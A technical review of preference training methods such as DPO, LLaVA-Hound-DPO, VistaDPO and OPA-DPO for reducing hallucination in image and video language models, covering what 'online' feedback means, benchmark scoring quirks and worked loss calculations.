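# Online preference feedback for reducing hallucination in multimodal language models

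## Hallucination, preference training and the meaning of "online"

Multimodal language models take images or video together with a written prompt and produce text, such as photo captions, answers to questions about recordings, and summaries of long footage. Their answers often describe objects or events that are not there. Researchers call any statement that the image or video does not support a hallucination. A common remedy is preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers to adjust the model so that the better answers become more likely relative to the worse ones. Researchers usually collect these pairs before training begins, but a newer group of methods makes part of the comparison during training. Their developers call this "online" training, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

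### How a video becomes an answer

Suppose a short clip shows a woman washing a cup and then pouring coffee into it. A user asks what happens, and the model's output is "A woman pours coffee into a cup and then washes the cup." The objects and both actions are correct, but the wrong order is enough to make the answer a hallucination.

Most of these models have three parts. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes them for still images. A visual encoder turns the picture into a series of numerical vectors, a connection module converts these into the form in which the language model receives words, and the language model writes the answer. A video model does the same with a sample of frames, which can be small. *PaMi-VDPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used 8 frames per clip for training and 32 for testing.

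The language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *EventHallusion*, write the score of the next token $y_t$ as

$$z_t = \text{logit}_\theta(y_t \mid V, x, y_{<t})$$

where $V$ is the video, $x$ the prompt and $y_{<t}$ the text so far. Nothing in the formula makes $V$ count for more than the other two. Once the answer begins "A woman pours coffee into a cup and then", the words alone make "drinks" or "washes" a likely continuation, whatever the frames contain.

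Zhang and colleagues trace errors about events to two such habits. One comes from text, where "person drinks coffee" is so common that a model may confirm it for a video in which nobody drinks. The other comes from captioned pictures, where a person next to a bicycle is usually riding it. *No Place to Hide* (2026) adds that the language side of these models has had far more training than the video encoder, which is often weaker.

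This tendency is easiest to measure on images. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, had four models describe photographs from COCO, a dataset with labels for 80 kinds of object. Roughly half of the objects that the models hallucinated were among the dataset's ten most frequent. *RLHF-V* (2023) compared how often models hallucinate objects typical of a scene. For the ten most common living-room objects, LLaVA-1.5 had a hallucination rate of 25.2% over all test images and 41.8% over images of living rooms, which suggests that it guesses objects from the type of scene.

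Language habits don't explain every error. *ELV-Halluc*, a video study, describes cases in which the model reads individual frames correctly but combines them into the wrong event. The answer about the cup could be one of these. Sometimes the needed frames are missing or outnumbered by irrelevant ones. In *Beneath the Scores*, Gong, Sun and Liu (2026) tested three video systems on recordings with a median length of 26 minutes, where the relevant stretch typically lasted 10 seconds. Sampling 64 evenly spaced frames from a video of that length yields one frame every 24 seconds. Accuracy was between 27% and 35% with the whole video as input, and between 47% and 49% with only the relevant stretch. Preference training seems unlikely to help much when the model never received the frames that show the event.

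### The DPO loss

The standard tool is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate model to score the answers. In the simplest case a pair consists of two answers to the same prompt about the same video. For the clip of the cup, the preferred answer $y_w$ says that the woman washes the cup and then fills it, and the rejected answer $y_l$ reverses the two. The loss, in the form that Yang and colleagues give for images, is

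$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, v)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, v)}\right]\right)$$

averaged over all pairs. Here $v$ is the image or video and $x$ the prompt. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, v)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to the whole answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same quantity for the reference model, a frozen copy from before DPO began. Each logarithm therefore measures how far an answer has become more or less likely since the start. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

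The formula comes from the more familiar problem of maximising a reward for good answers minus a penalty, weighted by the constant $\beta$, for moving away from the reference model. In the solution, the reward equals $\beta$ times the log-ratio, plus a term that depends only on the prompt and the picture. That term is the same for both answers, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. The difference between the two rewards, usually called the margin, is the quantity inside $\sigma$, and $\sigma$ of the margin is the model's implied probability that $y_w$ beats $y_l$.

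Take $\beta = 0.1$ and suppose that both answers start with a log-probability of −40.

| | Reference model | After training | Change | Change × β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer | −40 | −42 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Rejected answer | −40 | −60 | −20 | −2.0 |

Before training, the margin is 0 and the DPO loss is −log 0.5, or 0.693. Afterwards, the margin is −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8 and the loss is about 0.153. The loss has fallen even though the preferred answer is now less likely than before training, by a factor of $e^2$, or about seven. Further training on the pair may not repair this, because the size of each update is proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$, which has dropped from 0.5 to about 0.14. It would have dropped just as far if the same margin had come from the preferred answer becoming more likely.

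Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for this effect, in which the loss falls while the preferred answers become less likely. Because probabilities sum to one, other answers must have become more likely, and the loss has no term for them. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also makes the point that an answer that appears in no pair gets no preference signal. In the cup example, the added probability might go to a harmless paraphrase of the correct answer, to "A woman stands in a kitchen", which is true but uninformative, or to "A woman makes tea".

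Displacement can be severe. Razin and colleagues trained three text-only models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When "No" was the preferred answer and "Never" the rejected one, the probability of "No" in the smallest model, OLMo-1B, dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its low point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained the most probability. In a larger test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, with refusals as the preferred answers, but its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found displacement on test data too, so the effect is not limited to the training examples.

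In Razin and colleagues' theory, the preferred answer tends to lose more probability the more alike the model's internal representations of the two answers are. This is a concern for work on hallucination, where the natural pair is a correct sentence and a copy with one detail changed. A pair that differs only in the order of two events could plausibly show the effect, though shared wording does not guarantee similar representations and none of these experiments involved video.

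Ding and colleagues raise a separate objection to answer pairs. Both probabilities in the loss depend on the same video, so any difference between the two answers can widen the margin, including length or phrasing. If the preferred answers all come from a careful writer, the model can learn the careful style without correcting the mismatch between video and answer. Their alternative keeps the answer fixed and pairs the original video with an altered one that should make the answer less likely. The objection holds even if new answer pairs are generated at every training step, because both answers in a pair would still share one video.

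### Four things that "online" and "offline" can mean

Offline preference data, in the plain sense, are pairs fixed before training. Ding and colleagues criticize such data for becoming outdated as the model changes. Suppose a dataset contains 10,000 rejected answers that put events in the wrong order. A model that stops making this mistake after the first thousand will still train against it on the rest, and the dataset will not cover any new mistakes the model has picked up.

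Whether an answer is on-policy is a separate question, about which model would plausibly have produced it. In reinforcement learning, an answer is on-policy if it was sampled from the current model, so it stops being on-policy at the next update. Yang and colleagues use a looser test: an answer is on-policy if the reference model, from which training starts, gives it a probability above some small threshold. They argue that fine-tuning changes a model's sampling probabilities only slightly, so the reference model can stand in for the current one. By this definition, data can be both on-policy and offline, as when one samples answers from the reference model, saves them, and trains on the file.

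Papers differ in what they call "on-policy" and "off-policy". *OViP* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an image study, includes a run of DPO on fixed answers sampled from the model at an early stage. It labels this run "off-policy" because the model moves away from those answers as it trains. Yang and colleagues would call the same data on-policy. Both usages are defensible, but a reader who compares the two papers by their labels will get the comparison backwards.

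Iterative training falls between using fixed data and collecting feedback continuously. The developers train for a round, sample new answers from the latest model, have them judged, and train again on the new pairs. Within a round, the data stay fixed, as in offline training. They become more outdated the longer the round lasts, so the difference between offline and online training is a matter of degree.

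The last and strictest sense of "online" is feedback at each training step, though methods differ in what is new at each step. At every step, Liu and colleagues sample 16 answers from the current model, and a separate language model scores them against a reference answer. They then pair answers whose scores differ enough and generate an image to match the wrong one, so the answers, scores and images are all new. The method of Ding and colleagues is also called "online", but its answers come from an existing dataset and never change. Only the altered videos and the weights given to them are new, so the current model's own mistakes affect training only indirectly.

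Some of the later comparisons include group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no preference pairs. For each prompt, the model samples a group of answers and a scorer grades them. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

### How the main tests score

In the two main kinds of hallucination test, the model either answers yes-or-no questions or writes a description in which someone counts the errors.

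POPE, an image test by Li and colleagues, has the simplest design. Each of 500 COCO photographs comes with six questions of the form "Is there a chair in the image?", three about objects that are present and three about objects that are not. The absent objects are chosen at random, from the most frequent objects in the dataset, or from those that most often appear alongside what is in the picture (the "adversarial" version, and the hardest). The even balance exposes models that agree with everything. On the random version, MultiModal-GPT practically always said yes, so it identified every object that was present but had an accuracy of 50.03%.

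Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, re-annotated POPE's images and found that 9.3% of the "yes" labels were wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" labels. With corrected labels, the model that had the best average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) dropped to tenth of seventeen. Label errors distort the scores of strong models most, because these models make few real mistakes. *SpecLook* (2026) examined 234 answers that its system gave after a single view of the image and that POPE marked wrong. Under the new labels, 137 were correct and 41 were to questions dropped as ambiguous, leaving 56 real errors. A gain of about one point on the original POPE is therefore weak evidence that a method reduces hallucination.

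Yes-or-no testing of video works much the same way in VideoHallucer, but the scoring is stricter. Yuxuan Wang and colleagues (2024), in *VideoHallucer*, wrote questions in pairs: a basic one about something that the video supports and a hallucination question about something that it does not. For the clip of the cup these could be "Does the woman wash the cup before she fills it?" and "Does the woman fill the cup before she washes it?" The pair counts towards the overall score only if both answers are right. The questions fall into five categories:

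- relations between objects
- the order and timing of events
- fine visual detail
- added claims that are true of the world but not in the video
- added claims that are false

The pairing matters a great deal. On the 2024 *VideoHallucer* leaderboard, Video-LLaVA answered 95.1% of basic questions and 20.3% of hallucination questions correctly, but got both questions right in only 17.8% of pairs. Random guessing would get 25% of pairs right. GPT-4o reached 53.3% and humans 85%. More recent open systems can still lean towards yes. Gong and colleagues measured 88.3% on basic questions and 39.1% on pairs for a video agent named EVA. Any figure from this test needs checking for which score it reports, because the two can appear together. *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models* (2026) reports the paired score for some models and only the hallucination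 score, which is always at least as high, for others.

EventHallusion, the other main video test, has about 400 videos and 711 questions. Some videos show rare events throughout, some mix rare and common events, and some pair ordinary events with a misleading question. The scorer grades 409 yes-or-no questions by the first word of the answer. The other 302 questions ask for a description, and another language model judges whether the description agrees with the annotated event. Descriptions are much harder. In the original results, LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 64.8% on the yes-or-no questions and 6.3% on descriptions.

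Papers combine these two numbers in different ways. Ding and colleagues take the plain average, which gives their untrained base model 47.3%. *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026) weights by the number of questions, which would give the same answers 49.4%. The choice of average alone can therefore produce a two-point difference between papers. That paper also uses a newer judge, gpt-5.6-luna, whereas Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o.

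A correct answer also doesn't prove that the model used the video. Gong and colleagues checked the evidence behind apparently correct answers in their own tests on long videos and found that between 42% and 65% of those answers could lack support in the footage.

The description tests for images mostly use CHAIR, the share of the objects named in a description that are absent from the image. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies it to 1,004 images with the prompt "Describe this image." Software picks out the nouns, keeps those on the benchmark's list of annotated objects, and compares them with the labels for the image. It does not count invented objects that are missing from the list. Because a model can lower its CHAIR by naming fewer objects, AMBER also measures coverage, the share of the labelled objects that the description mentions. If an image has ten labelled objects and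 the description names five objects, one of them absent, CHAIR is 20% and coverage is 40%. AMBER also reports the share of descriptions with at least one absent object, and has a yes-or-no part on objects, their attributes and their relations.

Object HalBench similarly uses COCO images and reports a response-level rate (descriptions with at least one absent object) and a mention-level rate (absent objects among all mentions). Papers run the benchmark differently. *RLHF-V* used eight different prompts to make the results more stable, *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch* (2025) used 300 images, and *Aligning with Your Own Voice* (2026) used 500 random images with a single prompt. Prompt wording can have a large effect. When Li and colleagues changed "Generate a short caption of the image" to "Provide a brief description of the given image", the share of LLaVA's captions with an invented object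 rose from 32.7% to 62.7%.

AMBER and Object HalBench also calculate their object-level rates differently. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that AMBER computes CHAIR for each image and averages the results, whereas Object HalBench pools the mentions from all images before computing the rate. Suppose one image's description names two objects, one of them absent, and another's names eighteen, all present. AMBER's method gives 25% and Object HalBench's gives 5%.

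Both methods would give the answer about the cup a hallucination rate of zero, since the woman, the cup and the coffee are all in the picture.

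## LLaVA-Hound-DPO: preference pairs prepared before training

Human comparisons of video answers are expensive, and AI judges that could process video frames were also expensive in 2024. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, avoided both by having a text-only model judge the answers against a written description of the video. They present their system, LLaVA-Hound-DPO, as the first successful use of DPO on a large multimodal video model. Later papers still use it as the offline baseline.

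### Building the pairs

Zhang and colleagues collected 900,000 videos and took ten evenly spaced frames from each. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote a detailed caption for each set of frames. The researchers trained Video-LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on these captions and on 650,000 image captions. ChatGPT then wrote three questions with answers for each of 80,000 video captions, and the researchers trained the model on these 240,000 examples and 600,000 image examples. This supervised model was both the starting point and the reference model for DPO.

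LLaVA-Hound-DPO built its preference pairs from 20,000 questions, with six answers to each sampled from the supervised model. ChatGPT received the caption, the question, the reference answer and one of the sampled answers, and wrote a short explanation followed by a score from 1 to 5. In one example, a person draws currency symbols and the question asks for the second one. The caption identified it as a yen sign, so the answer "dollar sign" got a 2. Each pair consisted of a preferred answer that scored 3 or more and a rejected answer to the same question that scored below 3. Questions were discarded if all six answers scored 3 or more, or if all six scored below 3. The model was then trained with DPO on the remaining pairs, about 17,000, for three epochs, or roughly 420 steps.

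Zhang and colleagues report that the judging cost less than $20, at $1.50 per million tokens, and contrast this with $3,000 for 10,000 human comparisons in an earlier project. The $20 does not cover the captions. A caption has about 140 tokens, so at the GPT-4V price they quote ($30 per million tokens), the text of all 900,000 would cost nearly $3,800, before any charge for the frames. The $20 looks low even for the judging, since it buys about 13 million tokens, or 110 for each of the 120,000 answers, which is less than one caption. Perhaps ChatGPT scored several answers per request.

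Average accuracy on three sets of video questions rose from 62.65% with supervised training to 70.75% with DPO. ChatGPT also marked these answers, and the supervised model's average ranged from 62.65% to 74.83% depending on which of three ChatGPT versions was used. The gain from DPO varied less, from 7.2 to 9.9 points.

None of these tests counts hallucinations. Zhang and colleagues also built their own test with longer answers, and DPO helped there too, including on videos from sources outside the training data. But the same version of ChatGPT that had scored the training answers also graded this test, again with GPT-4V captions as evidence, so a model that had only learned which answers ChatGPT scores highly would also do well.

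### Captions as a stand-in for video

ChatGPT wrote the questions and reference answers from the same captions it later used for judging. A detail that GPT-4V left out of a caption is therefore likely to be missing from the questions and reference answers too. Suppose the caption of the clip with the cup mentions a woman, a sink and a pot of coffee, but not the order of her actions. The judge has no basis for scoring "washes the cup and then fills it" above the reverse. If the caption has the order wrong, the judge will tend to reject the correct answer.

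In the published version of the paper, Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2025) report that annotators checked 75 captions against the videos and found 21 incorrect items in 14 captions and 12 missing items in 8. One caption describes a truck as approaching the camera when it is driving away. Another, of a field hockey match, omits a change in the score from 0–2 to 1–2. Both mistakes concern change over time, which is hard to recover from ten separate frames.

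The true number of errors is probably higher. The caption with the truck also mentions the growing sound of its engine, although GPT-4V received only still frames, and the annotators did not list this as an error. They also can't have counted every omission, since they listed only twelve missing items in 75 videos and any caption leaves out most of what is visible.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the caption-based judge, ChatGPT, with GPT-4V working from the video frames. They used one pair of answers for each of 490 videos, and ChatGPT had preferred one answer in every pair. GPT-4V gave both answers the same score in 97 pairs. Excluding these ties, its preference matched ChatGPT's in 71% to 74% of cases, depending on the source of the videos. Including them, the two matched in 58% of all pairs. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47.

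This comparison is an imperfect test of the captions. Some of the disagreement may arise because GPT-4V did not receive the reference answer, not because captions replaced the video. But GPT-4V also wrote the captions, so both judges could miss details that it tends to overlook in the frames.

Waheed, Wu and colleagues (2025) test this more directly in *VideoJudge*. They gave text-only Qwen3 judges detailed descriptions written by a much larger video model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and compared their ratings with those of judges that received the frames. The table shows the best text-only result on each test next to the result for Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

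| Video test | Best text-only judge | Qwen2.5-VL-72B with the frames |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with target ratings, LLaVA-Video questions | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| Rank correlation with target ratings, VideoChatGPT questions | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Share of cases with the correct answer rated higher, LongVideoBench | 0.67 | 0.71 |

Waheed and colleagues conclude that a judge needs the video, but their results support this more clearly for large judges than for small ones. On LongVideoBench, the 8-billion-parameter text judge scored 0.64 and the 7-billion-parameter video judge scored 0.57. A good description can evidently help a judge more than weak vision. Relying on captions was a reasonable way for LLaVA-Hound-DPO to save resources in 2024, though it limited what a model could learn from the preference pairs.

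### Learning a style without the video

Ding and colleagues object that a model can learn the style of the preferred answers without correcting the mismatch with the video, and this objection would hold even if the judge were perfect.

Suppose the preferred answer for the clip with the cup is "The woman washes the cup, and then she pours coffee into it", and the rejected answer is "pours coffee, washes cup". The rejected answer has the wrong order and is also a fragment. If rejected answers in the dataset are often fragments, the model can learn to make full sentences more likely and fragments less likely, whatever the video shows. The table shows a model that has learned only this, with $\beta = 0.1$. In the second clip, which is not in the training data, the woman pours the coffee first and washes the cup afterwards.

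| | Training clip: washes, then pours | Second clip: pours, then washes |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-probability, full sentence | +6 | +6 |
| Change in log-probability, fragment | −12 | −12 |
| Margin in favour of the full sentence | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Correct answer | full sentence | fragment |
| DPO loss with the correct answer as preferred | 0.15 | 1.95 |

The loss on the training clip has dropped from 0.69 to 0.15, as it would have if the model had learned to check the order of events. The difference shows up only in a comparison with the second clip, which ordinary DPO never makes.

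Image experiments show that this happens in practice. In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Bunny-v1.0-3B, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without them. The model trained without images scored about the same or slightly better on MMHalBench, a test of questions about images, which suggests that what the model learned from DPO hardly depended on the images.

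Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, found the same weakness in reward models, which learn from preference pairs to score answers. They trained these models on three image datasets. When the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs, removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. The shortcuts did not transfer to the other two datasets, where reward models trained with images averaged 68.1%, compared with 91.4% on their own dataset.

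Length only partly explained the text-only models' accuracy, which fell little when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets so that preferred and rejected answers were equally often the longer one. On POVID, a dataset that creates rejected answers by inserting hallucinations into good ones, the models had learned to associate descriptive details irrelevant to the question with bad answers. These were separate scoring models, not models trained with DPO, but the training loss has the same form, so a model trained with DPO can learn the same shortcuts.

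It is uncertain how far this applies to LLaVA-Hound-DPO, because Zhang and colleagues report no run without the video. Their design removes one obvious cue, since both answers come from the same model. They also tried pairs in which ChatGPT's reference answer was preferred and the model's own answer was rejected. Accuracy on their own video test then fell to about 3 points below that of the supervised model. A difference in style between ChatGPT and the model is one possible explanation. Other cues remain even when one model writes both answers. The judge is instructed to consider clarity and completeness as well as accuracy, so fuller answers may win more often regardless of the video.

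### Errors of an earlier model

Zhang and colleagues call their preference data "on-policy", which is fair at the start of DPO. But the pairs stayed the same for all three passes and could become outdated, and the researchers did not check how likely the model was to produce those answers as training went on.

Accuracy in the video tests peaked after about two and a half passes through the training data, then levelled off or fell slightly. Outdated pairs or overfitting to a small dataset could have caused this, and the experiment cannot show which did.

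The mismatch is larger when someone uses the preference pairs to train a different model, because the pairs don't include that model's mistakes. *VistaDPO* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that PLLaVA, another 7-billion-parameter video model, answered both questions correctly in 38.1% of VideoHallucer's question pairs before training with the LLaVA-Hound method and in 36.2% afterwards. This is weak evidence because it covers only one model on one test, and the style shortcut could also produce this result.

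### VistaDPO: better pairs, still fixed

VistaDPO is the strongest case for the offline approach. Huang and colleagues built a dataset of 7,200 questions on 3,878 videos, drawn from 14 existing datasets. About 44% of the questions concern actions, changing attributes and relations, or the sequence of events, but only 200 concern sequence. Each question in the dataset has a preferred answer and two rejected ones, one wrong but relevant to the video and one unrelated to it. Trained annotators marked when the relevant objects appear and disappear, selected keyframes, and drew boxes around the objects. Two annotators worked independently on each video, and the team discarded samples on which they disagreed.

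The loss uses these labels to make several comparisons at once:

- the preferred answer against both rejected answers
- the video against an unrelated one
- the segment that shows the event against a segment that does not
- a keyframe against a copy with the key object masked

A further term works on individual tokens, so that a single wrong word such as "before" for "after" carries more weight.

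Huang and colleagues tested the method on two video hallucination benchmarks. These are the results for Video-LLaVA, in percent:

| Video test | Video-LLaVA | LLaVA-Hound-DPO | VistaDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer, basic questions | 95.1 | 83.4 | 98.2 |
| VideoHallucer, hallucination questions | 20.3 | 43.0 | 64.4 |
| VideoHallucer, both right | 17.8 | 29.5 | 54.3 |
| EventHallusion, yes-or-no questions | 45.9 | 33.3 | 67.2 |
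| EventHallusion, descriptions | 7.6 | 9.5 | 12.1 |

LLaVA-Hound-DPO does better than Video-LLaVA on hallucination questions and worse on basic ones, which suggests that part of its gain comes from answering "no" more often. VistaDPO improves on both, so answering "no" more often cannot explain its result. It raised PLLaVA's paired VideoHallucer score from 38.1% to 57.8%. Descriptions remain poor, with about one in eight judged correct for either model. On EventHallusion, Huang and colleagues' figures show that LLaVA-Hound-DPO slightly improved descriptions for both models and did worse on yes-or-no questions, although they write that it made descriptions worse.

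Most of VistaDPO's gain on VideoHallucer comes from plain DPO on its new preference pairs, which raised Video-LLaVA from 17.8% to 38.1%, rather than from its elaborate loss. Using both kinds of rejected answer then added 1.7 points, comparing whole videos 6.8, comparing segments 2.8, the token term 3.4 and the masked keyframes 1.5. The size of these later gains depends on the order in which the components were added. Removing only the segment comparison from the full method lowers the score by 1.3 points, compared with the 2.8 it added earlier.

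Huang and colleagues attribute the difference between 38.1% with plain DPO and 29.5% for LLaVA-Hound-DPO to the quality of their data, but other differences in training may also have contributed. The question-answering scores they report for LLaVA-Hound-DPO match those in the original paper to the decimal on three datasets. This suggests that they used the original system, with all its caption and supervised training, rather than applying DPO directly to Video-LLaVA.

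VistaDPO largely fixes the caption problem, because its annotators worked from the videos, and it also fixes much of the problem with the text-only comparison. As a check, Huang and colleagues reversed the videos for VideoHallucer's timing questions and changed the correct answers to match. Accuracy fell a lot for Video-LLaVA and LLaVA-Hound-DPO but only a little for VistaDPO, so VistaDPO's answers seem to depend more on the footage.

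In the repair, the printed formula for comparing videos pairs the original video with the preferred answer and the unrelated video with a rejected answer. This may be a misprint, since only the preferred answer appears in the surrounding text. If the code does the same as the formula, the style of the answers could still widen the margin.

VistaDPO does not address outdated errors. Huang and colleagues constructed the rejected answers from existing questions instead of sampling them from the model being trained, so the pairs may not match the mistakes that Video-LLaVA or PLLaVA would make. Constructed errors may also contain verbal cues like those Li and colleagues found in POVID.

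### Which problems need online feedback

Sampling new answers during training would not improve the captions. If the same judge scored the new answers against the same captions, it would miss the same errors, and the model would have more chances to learn which unsupported details are not penalized. The solution is to give the judge better evidence, which can be done with a fixed dataset.

The style shortcut does not require online training either. Wang and colleagues kept their 10,000 image pairs and added two things: a comparison between the original image and a crop of it, with the answer unchanged, and a term that penalizes reductions in the preferred answer's probability. On the image test Object HalBench, the share of Bunny's descriptions that contained an absent object was 44.3% after ordinary DPO and 27.0% after training with the two additions. Coverage on AMBER, also an image test,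 fell from 74.1% to 67.4%, so some of the improvement may come from mentioning fewer objects.

Other fixes keep the same pairs but weight them differently. Li and colleagues gave more weight to image pairs that a text-only model gets wrong, which raised average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 68.1% to 78.5%. *DA-DPO* (2026) accounts for each pair's difficulty to reduce overfitting when the data are unbalanced.

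New data is needed as the model changes only because the answers in the fixed pairs become less like the ones the model now gives. Neither LLaVA-Hound-DPO nor VistaDPO shows how much this affects performance, because neither compares its fixed pairs with pairs regenerated from the latest model.

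## OPA-DPO: corrections the model is unlikely to write itself

An expert can create a preference pair by correcting the model's own answer, so that training targets an error the model really made. Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn from such a correction if the model was very unlikely to write it. Their method, OPA-DPO (OPA for on-policy alignment), therefore fine-tunes the model on the corrections before DPO. Their tests used only still images, as in the other vision studies in this section.

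### Three kinds of preference pair

Yang and colleagues sort earlier methods by where the two answers in a pair come from.

Some methods start from a good answer and add errors. For POVID, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4V insert plausible mistakes into 17,000 reference answers (*Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*). For a picture of two men in a small boat with a television, the rejected answer gives them fishing poles. Yang and colleagues object that the model being trained did not make these errors itself. If it would never have mentioned fishing poles, it gains little from learning to avoid them, and its real errors may remain as likely as before. Yang and colleagues also place HALVA in this group, although *Aligning with Your Own Voice* points out that HALVA does not use DPO.

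This objection doesn't account for the second stage of POVID, which adds noise to the image during training so that the model relies more on language habits. At each position in the preferred answer, POVID takes the model's most likely word given the noisy image and puts it in the rejected answer. For example, after "There are a knife and", noise can make "fork" more likely than the correct "plate". The current model generates these rejected words anew at each training step. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the share of image descriptions that mentioned an absent object fell from 66.8% to 39.6% with GPT-4V's errors alone, to 50.4% with the noise alone and to 31.8% with both. Contrary to the objection, GPT-4V's inserted errors helped more than the model's own. But when Yang and colleagues retested the released model on Object HalBench, the rate was 50.7%, compared with 55.7% for the model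 before POVID training.

Other methods use expert corrections. For *RLHF-V*, people corrected 1,400 answers from the model Muffin. The corrected answers averaged 64 words and between two and three changed passages. The loss gives extra weight to those passages. HA-DPO and HSA-DPO use AI systems as the experts. With expert corrections, the rejected answer contains a real error, but the model being trained may be very unlikely to write the preferred one.

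*RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by sampling both answers from the model being trained. It generates several answers to the same prompt with different random seeds. A language model splits each answer into single claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and an open vision model judges each claim through a yes-or-no question. The answer with fewer rejected claims becomes the preferred one. Training was iterative, with four rounds of 4,000 prompts, each using new answers from the latest model and new judgements. Collecting the data took 48 hours on eight A100 processors, and training took 6 hours.

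This method reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench descriptions that mention an absent object from 54.5% to 10.5%, slightly below the 12.6% of the much larger model that judged the claims. In a human evaluation covering all kinds of error, the hallucination rate fell less, from 67.1% to 44.5%. Yang and colleagues object that both sampled answers can contain the same error. If both mention a chair that isn't there, the pair doesn't teach the model to stop mentioning it.

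The table shows the share of AMBER descriptions that mention at least one object not in the image, after training LLaVA-1.5-7B. Before that training, the share was 34.7%. The HALVA figure comes from its developers, and the others come from retests by Yang and colleagues.

| Kind of pair | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | Hallucination rate (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected errors | Reference answer | The same answer with errors added | POVID 34.3%, HALVA 32.2% |
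| Expert corrections | Corrected answer | Model's original answer | HA-DPO 35.6% |
| Two sampled answers | Sample with fewer errors | Sample with more errors | RLAIF-V 16.2% |

RLAIF-V is far ahead, but the methods also differ in their prompts, judges and amount of data. HSA-DPO is an exception among the larger models. It uses corrections written by a separate rewriting model, and its reported rate with LLaVA-1.5-13B is 13.4%, compared with 12.8% for OPA-DPO.

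Yu and colleagues ran a better-controlled comparison, using the prompts from *RLHF-V* throughout. On Object HalBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B had a hallucination rate of 10.1% after training on pairs of its own answers. The rate was 25.7% when they replaced the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones, even though these were more accurate.

This could mean that the human-corrected answers were too unlikely under the model. Yu and colleagues suspect instead that the model learned superficial differences between human-edited and machine-written text, the same style shortcut that can affect fixed video pairs. Another of their experiments supports their explanation. They trained four other models on pairs sampled from OmniLMM, a 12-billion-parameter model, and hallucination fell in those models too, sometimes by more than in OmniLMM itself. The four models had not generated these answers, but both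 answers in each pair came from OmniLMM, so style could not reveal which was preferred. The evidence is only suggestive, because the experiment did not measure how likely the four models were to generate OmniLMM's answers.

Sampling from the model is also not enough by itself. When Yu and colleagues had an open model give each answer one overall score instead of checking its claims, people agreed with only 66.7% of the resulting preferences. Training on those pairs barely changed the hallucination rate, which ended at 53.1%.

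### Can DPO learn a very unlikely answer?

Yang and colleagues support their view with an argument about the penalty for moving away from the reference model in the objective behind DPO. This penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers to a given prompt and image. If the reference model gives an answer a probability of zero and the trained model gives it any probability at all, the divergence is infinite. No finite reward can make up for that, so Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO can "never" learn a preferred answer whose probability is near zero.

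The conclusion holds at zero, but not near it. Language models normally compute token probabilities with a softmax function, which gives every token a probability above zero, so every answer has one too. Take a correction with a probability of $10^{-20}$ under the reference model, and suppose that training raises this to 10% while shrinking all other answers in proportion. The divergence is

$$0.1\log\frac{0.1}{10^{-20}} + 0.9\log\frac{0.9}{1-10^{-20}} \approx 4.37 - 0.09 \approx 4.3$$

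in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Yang and colleagues use, the penalty is 0.43.

In the exact solution of the objective, an answer's probability is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is its reward. If all other answers have equal rewards and $\beta = 0.1$, the correction's probability reaches 10% when its reward is about 4.4 higher than theirs. Under the preference model in the DPO loss, that difference corresponds to judges choosing the correction 98.8% of the time, which is plausible when the alternative contains an obvious error. With $\beta = 1$, the required difference would be 44, which no realistic set of judgements could establish. A low starting probability therefore makes the correction hard to learn, but not impossible, and the difficulty depends on $\beta$.

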